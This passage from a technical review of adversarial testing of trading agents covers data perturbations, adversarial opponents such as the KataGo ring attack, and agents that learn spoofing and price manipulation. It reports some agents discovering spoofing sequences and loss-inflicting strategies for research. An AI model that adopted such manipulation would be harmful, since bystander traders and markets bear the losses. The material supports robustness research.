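| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, feedforward | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

Guessing among three possible answers is right a third of the time, so the models were only slightly better than chance before the attack. The attack reduced the accuracy of the feedforward model for Ford to about 7%. Successful attacks on that model added an average of 0.4% to the number of shares in the book. The linear model was slightly less accurate on true data, but its accuracy fell less under attack.

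The Nvidia models were harder to attack because Nvidia shares cost about $180 each at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and had about a fifth of the trading volume. Each added Nvidia share is therefore a coarse change, so rounding to whole shares spoils a finely calculated attack. A search that works directly in whole shares might do better, so the Nvidia models may be less safe than they appear in the table.

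The attacks cost less than $1 on average, mainly because few of the orders traded within the minute. That figure comes from replayed data, so it leaves out how other traders would have responded.

### One alteration for many inputs

The attacks in the table also assume that the adversary knows the right answer and can see the whole minute before placing the first order. A universal perturbation avoids both assumptions because it is one fixed pattern of changes that the adversary calculates on old data and later applies to new data.

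Goldblum and colleagues calculated such patterns on past Ford data and tested them on new data. They counted only forecasts that had been correct and did not already match the adversary's target. A pattern calculated on the feedforward network moved 36% of that network's forecasts to the target and 40% of the LSTM's, while adding less than 1% to the order book. To make a model predict a fall, the adversary placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. In one attack calculated for a single minute of data, the orders were concentrated at the edges of the book, much as a human spoofer's are.

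A tester who tried only direct gradient attacks would have ranked the LSTM as the safest of the three Ford models. It lost the least accuracy under those attacks, apparently because its gradients gave little useful information, a problem known as gradient masking. But it was the easiest of the three to mislead with a pattern taken from another network.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) attacked forecasting models by altering the price feed. Their three neural networks, of different designs, used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether the share would be higher or lower five minutes later, and were right about two-thirds of the time.

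The researchers calculated each perturbation from only 120 samples over three trading days in January 2018. The procedure starts with no perturbation, takes a batch of samples, and counts how many forecasts are "up", the adversary's target. If there are too few, it finds the smallest extra change that would produce enough of them, adds it to the perturbation, and shrinks the total to the size limit if it exceeds the limit. It repeats this until the perturbation works on the required share of all samples.

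The finished patterns changed prices by about 0.02%, or one cent on a $50 share. Over the next six weeks, they produced an "up" forecast more than 92% of the time on average, while random changes of the same size shifted the share of "up" forecasts by no more than two percentage points. The patterns were least effective in the fifth week, in early February, when the market fell sharply several times. The researchers suggest that a pattern calculated in normal conditions cannot easily make such a fall look like a coming rise.

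The 92% includes forecasts that were already "up" before the attack. If a model predicts "up" half the time on true data, a pattern that does nothing scores 50%. A score of 92% then means the attack changed 42 of the other 50 forecasts in every hundred, or 84%. That rate is still high, and it is the fairer number to compare with other attacks.

Reusing the pattern on a live agent would be harder than the tests suggest. The pattern assigns a different change to each of the 25 minutes in the window. The window moves forward every minute, so each stored price would then need the change assigned to its new position. If the agent keeps its own record of past prices, the adversary can't alter them. Nehemya and colleagues tested separately sampled windows, so their results don't show how well the attack works on an agent that makes a new forecast every minute.

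Neither forecasting study measured trading losses. A trading program might not act on a false "up" forecast because it already holds the maximum number of shares it is allowed, or because the expected gain is too small to cover its trading costs. To find out how much money a wrong forecast costs, a tester has to attack the complete agent, including the rules that turn forecasts into orders.

### Choosing when to attack

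An adversary that can alter the data at only a few steps has to choose those steps well. Faghan and colleagues picked steps at random, and even attacks on a small share of them lowered the simple agent's total reward. A common alternative is to attack only when the gap between the victim's best and worst action scores exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that the scores for buying, holding and selling are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 at 10:00, and 0.90, 0.40 and −0.60 at 10:05. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 0.02 to 1.50. By the agent's own estimate, a mistake could do far more harm at 10:05, so an attacker following this rule waits until then. The rule's weakness is that the action is also harder to change then, because buying leads holding by 0.50 instead of 0.01.

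The rule also overlooks what happens afterwards. *Deep-attack over the deep reinforcement learning* makes this objection and instead trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, accounting for both effectiveness and stealth. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks On Observations In Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and Zhou (2021) raise a similar problem with the choice of what to alter. Methods borrowed from image recognition and similar tasks may miss the changes that reduce total reward the most, because they generally do not explore how the environment develops after each action.

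In trading, the victim can often correct a single mistake at the next step. For example, an agent may want to sell 1,000 shares while the price is falling by five cents a minute. If the adversary blocks the sale once, the agent sells a minute later and is $50 worse off. Blocking it for ten minutes costs the agent $500.

Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied attacks confined to a short run of consecutive steps. They argue that this is more realistic than assuming an adversary can interfere at any scattered steps it chooses. On simulated robots, these attacks were as effective as attacks at scattered steps. Whether that holds for trading agents is an open question, but these attacks are also a good model of a data feed that breaks for a few minutes.

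### Copying a hidden victim

An adversary without the victim's weights can calculate its attack on a copy of the victim. It can make the copy by imitation learning, recording what the victim observed and did and training a new network to predict the victim's actions from those observations. Market prices are often public, but the victim's cash and position are not, so the adversary may have to infer them from a record of the victim's trades.

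The copy doesn't have to be accurate, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component. Suppose the copy of the three-input victim has weights of 0.6, −0.7 and 0.2 instead of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. All three signs are right, so it yields the same attack. If the copy gets the sign of the third weight wrong, the attack still lowers the victim's score by (0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3)ε = ε, and the victim's action flips at ε = 0.04 instead of 0.025.

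Faghan and colleagues also explored imitating trading policies in another version of their paper. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, describes research in which attacks built on copies of an agent markedly reduced the hidden original's performance, even when the copies had learned from imperfect records. Casper (2021), in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also used imitation, to train adversaries that need few or no queries to the victim.

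An attack can also work on a model that the attacker hasn't copied. When Nehemya and colleagues tested three networks on IBM and Apple shares, patterns calculated on one network produced the target forecast 93–95% of the time on the other two. This was an easy case because the networks shared training data and the code that prepared their inputs. The researchers warn that inexperienced traders who rely on the same open-source software may also share weaknesses. A firm with its own data and indicators should be harder to attack this way, though the study doesn't test how much harder.

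### Can an outsider change the data?

An adversary can alter the data an agent sees without reaching the exchange. Nehemya and colleagues consider an intruder on the connection between a broker and an agent, a dishonest broker, and a hacked broker that unknowingly passes on false data. The last two could mislead every customer who relies on that broker's data. A trader can compare feeds from several brokers, but this costs money, and small timing differences between honest feeds also produce mismatches. It is still fair to object that the most powerful versions of these attacks test a threat that hardly exists, since no outsider can edit an exchange's data feed.

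The tests are also defended as a measure of sensitivity to bad data from any source, including software bugs and mistyped orders, which do create errors in market data. A successful gradient attack shows how bad the result could be if such errors happened to fall in the worst possible pattern. It is weak evidence of how often accidental errors will cause trouble, because ordinary errors don't line up with the victim's gradient, and random changes did little damage in both forecasting studies.

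A tester concerned with faults should therefore reproduce real ones, such as frozen prices, missing minutes and late data. Faghan and colleagues tested late data by giving their agents the previous step's observation instead of the latest one at 10% to 100% of steps. This attack needs no gradient or knowledge of the victim, and they report a significant effect on performance. A step lasts one minute for the simple agent but an hour for the TensorTrade agent, so only the simple agent's delay resembles a brief network problem. The tester should set the delay in seconds or minutes, based on the firm's records of past outages.

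Outsiders can also change the data by placing real orders, a method Goldblum and colleagues simulated. A learning program may discover how to profit by moving prices. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market where its own trades shifted the price. At intermediate volatility, the agent found profitable manipulation strategies without being given the market's formula, even with little training data.

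## Training an opponent to trade or play against the agent

An adversarial policy is an opponent that learns by trial and error to beat one particular victim. In a game it makes legal moves, and in a market it places orders that appear in the order book the victim reads, but it never alters the victim's data feed directly. Because it learns from whole episodes, it can discover attacks that take many steps to set up, such as buying shares cheaply before pushing the price up.

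### From a frozen victim to a tested adversary

The tester first freezes the victim, so that its weights no longer change. For the adversary, the victim then becomes part of the market. At each step, the simulator runs the victim's network on the current state, collects the adversary's order, processes both along with the background traders' orders, and gives the adversary the next state. If T is the probability of the next state in the full problem and π_v is the victim's policy, the adversary faces

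T_a(s′ | s, a) = Σ_v π_v(v | s) · T(s′ | s, a, v),

where a is the adversary's action and the sum runs over the victim's possible actions v. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a single learner, so standard reinforcement-learning algorithms apply. If the victim kept learning, these probabilities would shift while the adversary trained.

Next comes the reward. A simple choice is

r = −(change in the victim's wealth) + λ · (change in the adversary's wealth),

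where λ sets how much the adversary's own money counts. Suppose one strategy costs the victim $900 and the adversary $600, while another costs the victim $500 and earns the adversary $100. With λ = 0, the first strategy scores 900 and the second 500, so the adversary learns to be a saboteur. With λ = 1, the scores are 300 and 600, and it learns the profitable attack. A tester who fears both kinds of rival can train one adversary of each.

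The adversary's reward may use the victim's private account, because the tester owns the victim and can read it. But if the threat model describes a rival who sees only public data, the adversary's inputs must exclude the victim's cash and position.

The simulator should enforce the adversary's limits on capital and order size by refusing any order that exceeds them. A penalty in the reward is weaker, because if the reward subtracts 1,000 points for breaking a limit but adds 3,000 for the resulting damage, the adversary will learn to break it.

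After training, the tester freezes the adversary as well and runs it on random seeds not used in training. If the tester trained several adversaries and kept the best, the new seeds must also differ from those used to choose it, or luck will inflate the result.

A successful adversary sets a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. For example, against the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, an adversary that has learned to play paper in 80% of rounds and rock in the rest gains 0.20 points a round, while the best response gains 0.25. In a complicated market, nobody knows how much the best response would gain, so an adversary may fail to beat the victim only because its training was too short.

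### Robots that win lying down

The procedure comes from simulated robot contests. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that an attacker usually cannot edit what another agent sees, and they gave trading as one example.

The victim agents had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against older versions of their opponents, a method called self-play. The adversaries trained for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

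In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have confused the runner. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move, and each won less than 1% of these contests. In a penalty shootout, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the adversary's success there can be explained without a clever attack.

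They also "masked" the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its input with a fixed, typical value. The masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time. But it won 99% of the time against the adversary, which shows that the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw.

The method's success varied by game and by victim. In sumo wrestling a robot loses if it falls, so the adversary couldn't win by lying down and learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. This beat one victim in 88% of contests, but against two others it won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries also did worse in sumo between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers described the opponent's position instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of its input.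 However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs. If they are right, an agent that reads forty order-book numbers should be easier to attack than a market maker that observes only the time and its inventory.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory.

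KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program can also explore possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, and the number of visits measures how much it explores. Without search, KataGo was comparable to a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, the researchers estimated that it was already much stronger than the best humans.

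The adversary also used tree search. A self-play program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself, but the adversary was playing a different program. So its search used its own network on its own turns and drew replies from the victim's network on the victim's turns. This requires a form of gray-box access that lets the adversary run the victim's network on any position.

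The faster version of this search treats the victim as playing straight from its network without looking ahead, and this turned out to be good enough. A more faithful version simulates the victim's whole search at every step, which multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits, for example 4,096.

A new adversary loses nearly every game against a superhuman opponent and learns little from its losses. The researchers therefore started it against an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Later they also increased the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary learned only from its own turns because it was meant to exploit KataGo's moves, not imitate them.

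The first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary won by luring KataGo into passing too early. Under the computer-Go scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for a large area that still contained a few of the adversary's stones. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

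They repeated the attack on this repaired version and found a far more serious weakness. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
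|:---|---:|---:|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These games used KataGo without the added passing rule, so the adversary wasn't exploiting a side effect of that rule. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so no single ranking of strength describes all three. Similarly, a trading adversary that would lose money against most traders may still ruin one victim, so a tester shouldn't discard it for doing badly against the others.

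Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power spent on KataGo, over 100 times as much as training the first. An adversary that beat the latest KataGo network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. Attacks learned on the early version did not work on the later ones either. A firm that regularly updates its trading agent therefore can't assume that a test of last month's version covers this month's.

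Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponents'.

Humans transferred the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer assistance. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server unconnected to the researchers. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

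So people can use an attack without the program that found it. Even if a trading firm keeps its weights secret, a rival who finds a strategy that beats an open-source agent can try it by hand against the firm's agent, provided the strategy is simple enough to describe in a sentence. KataGo's developers have since added ring positions to its training, which stopped this adversary but not a retrained one.

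Go enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. Ordinary use by many skilled people can therefore miss weaknesses that a deliberate search finds. Wang and colleagues mention that similar failures in automated trading could have dire consequences, but a trading adversary would face a harder task because its victim's holdings are hidden, other traders interfere, and prices also move for reasons unrelated to either side.

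### An adversarial trader in a simulated stock market

Ataiefard and Hemmati applied the method, previously used on robots, to trading agents. They attacked three agents: a baseline with a single network, an ensemble that uses whichever of three learning algorithms is performing best, and an industrial partner's agent, whose details are confidential. They tested each against an adversary in three configurations of the ABIDES simulator, with different mixtures of background traders.

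Each episode was one trading day, from 9:30 to 16:00. Both agents read the market and could trade every 20 milliseconds, or about 1.17 million times a day. The adversary trained on four days of simulated data and started with the same budget as its victim. For each of 50 test episodes, the researchers ran the same market twice, once with the adversary and once without.

| Victim and market | Mean reward, undisturbed | Mean reward, attacked | Share of returns the victim lost | Share of portfolio the adversary lost | Share of victim's losses from direct trades |
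|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline, 1 | 0.541 | −0.484 | 83% | 16% | 18% |
| Baseline, 2 | 0.318 | −1.093 | 95% | 14% | 12% |
| Baseline, 3 | 0.332 | −1.146 | 86% | 20% | 17% |
| Ensemble, 1 | 0.727 | −0.051 | 74% | 29% | 14% |
| Ensemble, 2 | 0.611 | −0.823 | 75% | 28% | 14% |
| Ensemble, 3 | 0.698 | −0.983 | 74% | 21% | 15% |
| Industrial, 1 | 0.598 | −0.291 | 71% | 38% | 10% |
| Industrial, 2 | 0.919 | −1.094 | 64% | 39% | 14% |
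| Industrial, 3 | 0.859 | −0.432 | 66% | 43% | 13% |

The adversary lost more of its portfolio when attacking better victims, averaging 17% against the baseline agent, 26% against the ensemble and 40% against the industrial agent. Statistical tests on the 50 episodes leave little doubt that the victims' rewards differed with and without the adversary.

Direct trades explain so little of the damage that Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude the adversary mostly worked by making the order book unfamiliar to the victim. That is possible, but price pressure is a simpler explanation. An adversary that buys heavily raises the price for every buyer, including a victim that interprets the order book correctly and buys from someone else.

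A version of the masking test could separate these two causes. The tester would remove the adversary's waiting orders from the copy of the book that the victim reads, but leave them in the market. If the victim's losses mostly disappear, those orders had misled it. If the losses remain, price pressure from the adversary's trades is the more likely cause.

### Problems with the stock-market test

The adversary knew more than a real rival would. Its reward was

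R = (B + P − P̂) · α + |π(a | S) − π(â | Ŝ)|.

In the first part, B is cash, P and P̂ are the values of a portfolio before and after the adversary's action, and α is a scaling factor. In the second part, π(a | S) is the probability the victim's network gives to its chosen action a in the undisturbed state S, and π(â | Ŝ) is the probability it gives to its chosen action â after the adversary changes the state to Ŝ.

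Markets don't publish these probabilities. Ataiefard and Hemmati say that a trader's chosen actions are public on many platforms, but even if they are, an observer sees only what the victim did, not how close it came to doing something else. During the attack, the adversary also received the victim's output and the profit on each of its actions. The results therefore best describe attacks by an insider or by a rival with a working copy of the agent.

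The paper also doesn't make clear whose portfolio P is in the formula. If it belongs to the adversary, the first part rewards the adversary when its own portfolio loses value, and nothing in the formula measures the victim's loss. The second part can also be zero when an attack succeeds, for example if the adversary's order changes the victim from buying with 80% probability to selling with 80% probability.

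To measure how much the victim's decisions changed, the paper uses nearly the same expression, divided by π(a | S). This may explain why the output of the industrial agent in the second market changed the least of the nine combinations, by 16.2%, even though its reward fell the most.

The claim that the adversary used "427.77% less budget" than the baseline victim can't be right as worded, because a budget can't shrink by more than 100%. The number comes from dividing the victim's average loss of 87.94% by the adversary's 16.66%, which gives 5.28, and then subtracting 1. It compares losses and doesn't measure how much capital each side used.

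The victim's percentage also appears to be a share of the returns it would otherwise have made, while the adversary's appears to be a share of its starting budget. If both started with $100,000 and the victim would have made $2,000, the attack would cost the victim about $1,760 and the adversary about $16,660, roughly nine times as much.

The rewards and the returns are also hard to reconcile. For the baseline and the ensemble, the reward is the change in portfolio value, so a negative average means the portfolio shrank. But a victim that lost 74% of its returns would still have made a profit. Averaging percentages episode by episode can give a different result from averaging dollars, but the paper doesn't say whether this explains the discrepancy.

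Ataiefard and Hemmati compare the attack only with no attack. They report no control in which a trader places random orders of equal size, so some of the damage may come from the extra trading alone. The study is still good evidence that hostile trading can badly hurt these agents in this simulator. A repeat should use only public data and add the random trader.

### How profit-seeking agents come to manipulate

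A learning agent can harm others even if its reward has no term for harming them. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gives the simplest demonstration. It models a trader on a small grid where each square represents a different holding of two contracts in a rising market. One square is blocked because nobody is selling the contract the trader wants, and a spoofing action moves the blockage elsewhere.

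Martínez-Miranda and colleagues computed the best action in each square. From one starting point, a spoofer reached the goal in two steps and an honest trader in four. When they raised the penalty for each manipulative action from 1 point to as much as 4.53 points, to represent fines, only honest actions remained optimal. Spoofing persisted when it worked only half the time, or one time in ten. The model is more informative about the incentives to manipulate than about how an agent discovers manipulation, because the researchers supplied the manipulative actions.

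Byrd gave his agent only ordinary actions: buy at once, post a buy order slightly below the current price, refresh that order, cancel it, sell, or wait. Its reward was trading profit minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. After ten simulated days of training, the agent had learned to buy shares, post large buy orders to make demand look strong, sell once other traders had raised the price, and cancel the buy orders. With orders of 1,500 shares, it made about $121,000 a day, while an agent that could only buy, sell or wait made $405.

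Byrd had first checked that spoofing was profitable in this market, where ten fast traders predict prices from order book imbalance. His experiment shows that a learning agent will find such an opportunity if one exists, but not how often one exists in real markets.

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas use Nasdaq data to measure how order arrivals vary with the imbalance at the best prices. They call a book buy-heavy if the imbalance is above 1/3 and sell-heavy if it is below −1/3. In April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.525 times a second in a buy-heavy book, with an average size of 62 shares. In a sell-heavy book they arrived 0.060 times a second and averaged 146 shares. Traders therefore bought about 33 shares a second in a buy-heavy book and 9 in a sell-heavy one, so someone with a waiting sell order has a strong reason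 to make the book look buy-heavy.

Their model contains a market maker that is rewarded for profit and penalized for holding inventory. It has no spoofing action, but it can post a large order on one side and then an order on the other. For every stock they examined, some range of penalties made spoofing part of the best strategy. The market maker spoofs more often when the penalty is lower, because the inventory it would take on if the large order traded counts less against it. A firm that lowers the inventory penalty to earn more could therefore produce a manipulative agent by accident.

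The model also shows why cancelling is an unreliable sign of intent. The market maker can sometimes benefit when its large order trades, because the imbalanced order book helps it close the position quickly at a profit. Two market makers that learn while trading in the same market can come to exploit each other's spoofing sequences in a coordinated way.

These results depend on other traders reacting to a false imbalance much as they do to a real one, although Cartea and colleagues find that the spoof need not work every time. Fabre and Challet estimate that 31% of large orders in cryptocurrency order books could have spoofed the market.

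An agent can manipulate prices without placing misleading orders. Suppose each trade moves the price by one cent regardless of its size. A trader buys 100 shares ten times, paying $50.00, then $50.01, and so on up to $50.09, for an average of $50.045. The price is now $50.10, so selling all 1,000 shares in one trade brings in $55 more than the trader paid for them. The trader profits if the extra cost of trading so quickly is less than $55. In real markets, larger trades move prices more, but less than proportionally, which leaves some room for the same trick.

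Tsaknaki and colleagues built their simulated market on this effect. Their agent had to start and finish with no shares, so any expected profit came from its own influence on the price. They compared it with a conventional method that already had the correct formula for the market and only had to estimate its parameters. The conventional method did better at low volatility, where its estimates were accurate. The learning agent did better at intermediate volatility, and neither found the manipulation at high volatility. A tester who trains an adversary only in a highly volatile market could therefore miss an attack that works when volatility is lower.

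### Who pays for the manipulation

Byrd reports the average daily result for each type of trader. Multiplying each average by the number of traders of that type shows how much each type gained or lost in total per day when the learning agent posted orders of 1,500 shares.

| Type of trader | Number | Average result each | Total |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learning agent | 1 | +$120,997 | +$0.12 million |
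| Fastest order-book trader | 1 | −$101,012 | −$0.10 million |
| Other order-book traders | 9 | −$546,697 | −$4.92 million |
| Traders with a private estimate of value | 500 | +$2,068 | +$1.03 million |
| Traders that place random orders | 500 | +$7,732 | +$3.87 million |

The gains and losses balance to within a few hundred dollars. The order-book traders lost about $5 million a day, and the manipulator kept only 2.4% of it. Nearly all the rest went to a thousand bystanders, who happened to be selling when the order-book traders overpaid or buying when those traders sold too cheaply. Measuring the harm by the manipulator's profit would therefore underestimate it by a factor of about forty.

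The order-book trader closest to the exchange had the fastest connection and lost less than a fifth as much as the others. With orders of 1,000 shares, it made money. The same policy may therefore look safe or brittle depending on its connection speed, so testers should give the victim the delay it has in practice.

The manipulator also had rare but catastrophic losing days, probably because other traders filled orders that it meant to cancel. In a further experiment, Byrd trained a separate network to recognise spoofing from the orders of a hand-programmed spoofer, then used it to steer the agent away from spoofing. The steered agent still made about $22,000 a day, and the network rarely flagged its trades as spoofing. Yet the order-book traders other than the fastest lost about $84,000 a day each, compared with less than $2,000 when they faced the restricted agent. A tester who bans recognisable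 spoofing to model a law-abiding rival may therefore still have an adversary that does serious damage.

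## Finding the market conditions that hurt the agent most

A trading agent can lose heavily even without a rival, for example when prices slide all afternoon while buyers disappear. A tester can search for such conditions with an environment adversary, a program that sets features of the market, such as the price trend or the flow of orders. The adversary does not trade and needs no capital, so it is constrained only by the limits on those features.

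### A game between a market maker and its market

The clearest example is the game that Spooner and Savani built on a standard equation-based model. The price starts at 100 and moves at random through a session of 200 steps. At each step the market maker chooses how far below the price to buy (δ⁺) and how far above it to sell (δ⁻). Each trade is for one unit, and trades at a quote arrive at the rate

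λ = A·exp(−kδ).

A is the rate at which orders reach the market, and k, the depth decay, sets how quickly trades become less frequent as the quote moves away from the price. With A = 140 and k = 1.5, a quote placed exactly at the price would trade about 140 times a session, and one placed 0.667 away about 52 times. The drift b is the average change in the price over a whole session.

Spooner and Savani trained market makers in three settings:

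- In the fixed setting, b = 0, A = 140 and k = 1.5 throughout.
- In the random setting, the simulator draws new values at the start of each session and keeps them to the end. Drift lies between −5 and 5, A between 105 and 175, and k between 1.125 and 1.875.
- In the strategic setting, a learning adversary picks values from the same ranges at every step. It also sees the market maker's inventory, and the game is zero-sum.

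### One step worked by hand

A game with a single step, lasting the whole session, is small enough to solve on paper. If the market maker starts with an inventory of H units, its expected gain is

f = λ⁺(δ⁺ + b) + λ⁻(δ⁻ − b) + bH.

The agent earns the quote distance on each unit it buys or sells. It also earns the drift on units it buys, but misses the drift on units it sells. The last term is the drift on the units it already holds.

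Suppose A = 140, k = 1.5 and H = 10, and the adversary can set b between −0.5 and 0.5. A market maker that expects no drift does best with both quotes at 1/k = 0.667. It then expects 51.5 trades on each side, and f = 68.7 + 10b. The adversary chooses b = −0.5 and cuts the gain to 63.7.

To remove this weakness, collect the terms that contain b:

b(λ⁺ − λ⁻ + H).

If the market maker expects to sell exactly 10 more units than it buys, the bracket is zero and the drift makes no difference. Many pairs of quotes have this property. To find the best pair, take the derivative of f with respect to each quote and set it to zero, which gives

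δ⁺ = 1/k − b and δ⁻ = 1/k + b.

With these quotes, the bracket is zero at b ≈ −0.065, so the market maker should buy 0.731 below the price and sell 0.602 above it. It expects to buy 46.7 units and sell 56.7, and it earns 68.3 at every b.

Spooner and Savani do not give these figures or those in the table below, which come from putting the numbers above into f.

| Quotes (buy, sell) | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 |
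|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal (0.667, 0.667) | 63.7 | 68.7 | 73.7 |
| Balanced (0.731, 0.602) | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Printed formula (0.167, 1.167) | −0.8 | 46.6 | 93.9 |
| Printed formula, signs corrected (1.167, 0.167) | 83.9 | 46.6 | 9.2 |

The third row uses the equilibrium printed in the 2020 paper, δ± = 1/k ± b, with b at its lower limit because the inventory is positive. Its signs are the reverse of those that follow from f, so the market maker buys aggressively while the price falls. Correcting the signs is not enough in this example, because the market maker then bets everything on the price falling and the adversary only has to make it rise.

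The balanced quotes work like insurance. They cost 0.3 when there is no drift and save 4.7 when the drift is at its worst.

### What the learning adversary found

In the full game, each step is only 1/200 of the session, so few units trade during it and the drift acts mostly on inventory the market maker already holds. The trained adversary learned a rule consistent with this, with just two settings: push the price down when the market maker's inventory is positive, and up when it is negative. The market maker's main defence is to keep its inventory close to zero.

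Adverse selection tends to leave a market maker holding the most units when they are about to lose value. This effect is similar to that of an adversary setting the drift to hurt one market maker, although nobody in a real market does that.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. They trained each adversary first and then froze it, whereas both sides learned together in the original experiment. The table shows average profit per session, plus or minus one standard deviation, for agents without an inventory penalty. In these tests, every agent faced the fixed market, whatever it had trained against.

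| Trained against | Original | Replication |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Fixed market | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 66.8 ± 11.3 |
| Random markets | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 61.0 ± 4.1 |
| Adversary controlling b | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 61.1 ± 4.1 |
| Adversary controlling A | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 54.6 ± 4.1 |
| Adversary controlling k | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 54.6 ± 4.1 |
| Adversary controlling all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 57.7 ± 3.5 |

In the original, training against an adversary that controlled the drift nearly halved the variation in the agent's profit and lowered its average by about 2%. Profit varied less because the agent's inventory at the end of the session did too, with its standard deviation falling from 7.6 units to 2.1. Little risk was then left to remove, because much of the remaining variation came from the random arrival of trades. With quotes about 0.72 from the price, the agent expects about 95 trades, and their random arrival alone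 gives profit a standard deviation of about 0.72 × √95 ≈ 7.

Training in random markets helped much less than training against a strategic adversary. When Spooner and Savani moved agents from the fixed market to random ones, the variance of profit rose by 98% for agents trained in the fixed market and by 86% for agents trained in random ones. Average profit did not change for the agents trained in the fixed market. Spooner and Savani report that the agents trained against the strategic adversary also did better in random and strategic markets.

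The replication also found that the adversary with all three powers produces the steadiest agent. Unlike the original, it found that random training brought most of the benefit and that robustness reduced average profit by 14%. The small variation in its profits is also hard to explain. For the agent in the last row, the reported quotes imply that order arrivals alone should make profits vary by about 7, twice the figure in the table. Until someone explains the gap, the original is the better guide to how much adversarial training helps.

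### Hard markets and brittle policies

In the original, giving the adversary control over only A or only k did not help. The adversary sets A as low as possible or k as high as possible at every step, whatever the agent does, so the agent learns to trade in a quieter market but not to manage its inventory.

A tester who searches for the largest loss can make the same mistake. In the quietest market the adversary can create, with A = 105 and k = 1.875, equal quotes of 0.667 earn 40.1 instead of 68.7. The best possible quotes there (0.533) earn only 41.2, so the market maker could have avoided just 1.1 of the 28.6 lost, and the poor market accounts for the rest. The tester should therefore compare the agent's result with what a good policy could have earned in the same conditions.

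### When the agent may refuse to quote

A market maker might also protect itself by withdrawing from a bad market, since exchange rules allow it to stop quoting for some of the time. The London Stock Exchange asks registered market makers to quote for at least 90% of the required period, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse asks for 50% of daily trading hours on a monthly average.

Wang and colleagues let one agent choose not to quote, and let another also choose to quote on only one side. When either agent quoted, it used the prices that an earlier agent had learned. The extra options made little difference. For the agent trained against the strongest adversary, having all the options raised the ratio of average profit to its standard deviation from 16.54 to 16.64. Every agent quoted on both sides more than 96% of the time.

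The researchers suggest that the learned quotes already controlled the risk, and that the agents stood to lose little because each trade was for a single unit. A market maker that can receive an order for thousands of shares just before a crash has more reason to withdraw, and the experiment provides little evidence about that case.

### Clustered orders and price impact

In the 2020 game, one trade does not make the next more likely, and trades never move the price. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, changed both. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

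λₙ₊₁ = λₙ + κ(A − λₙ)Δt + γ·(trades in step n).

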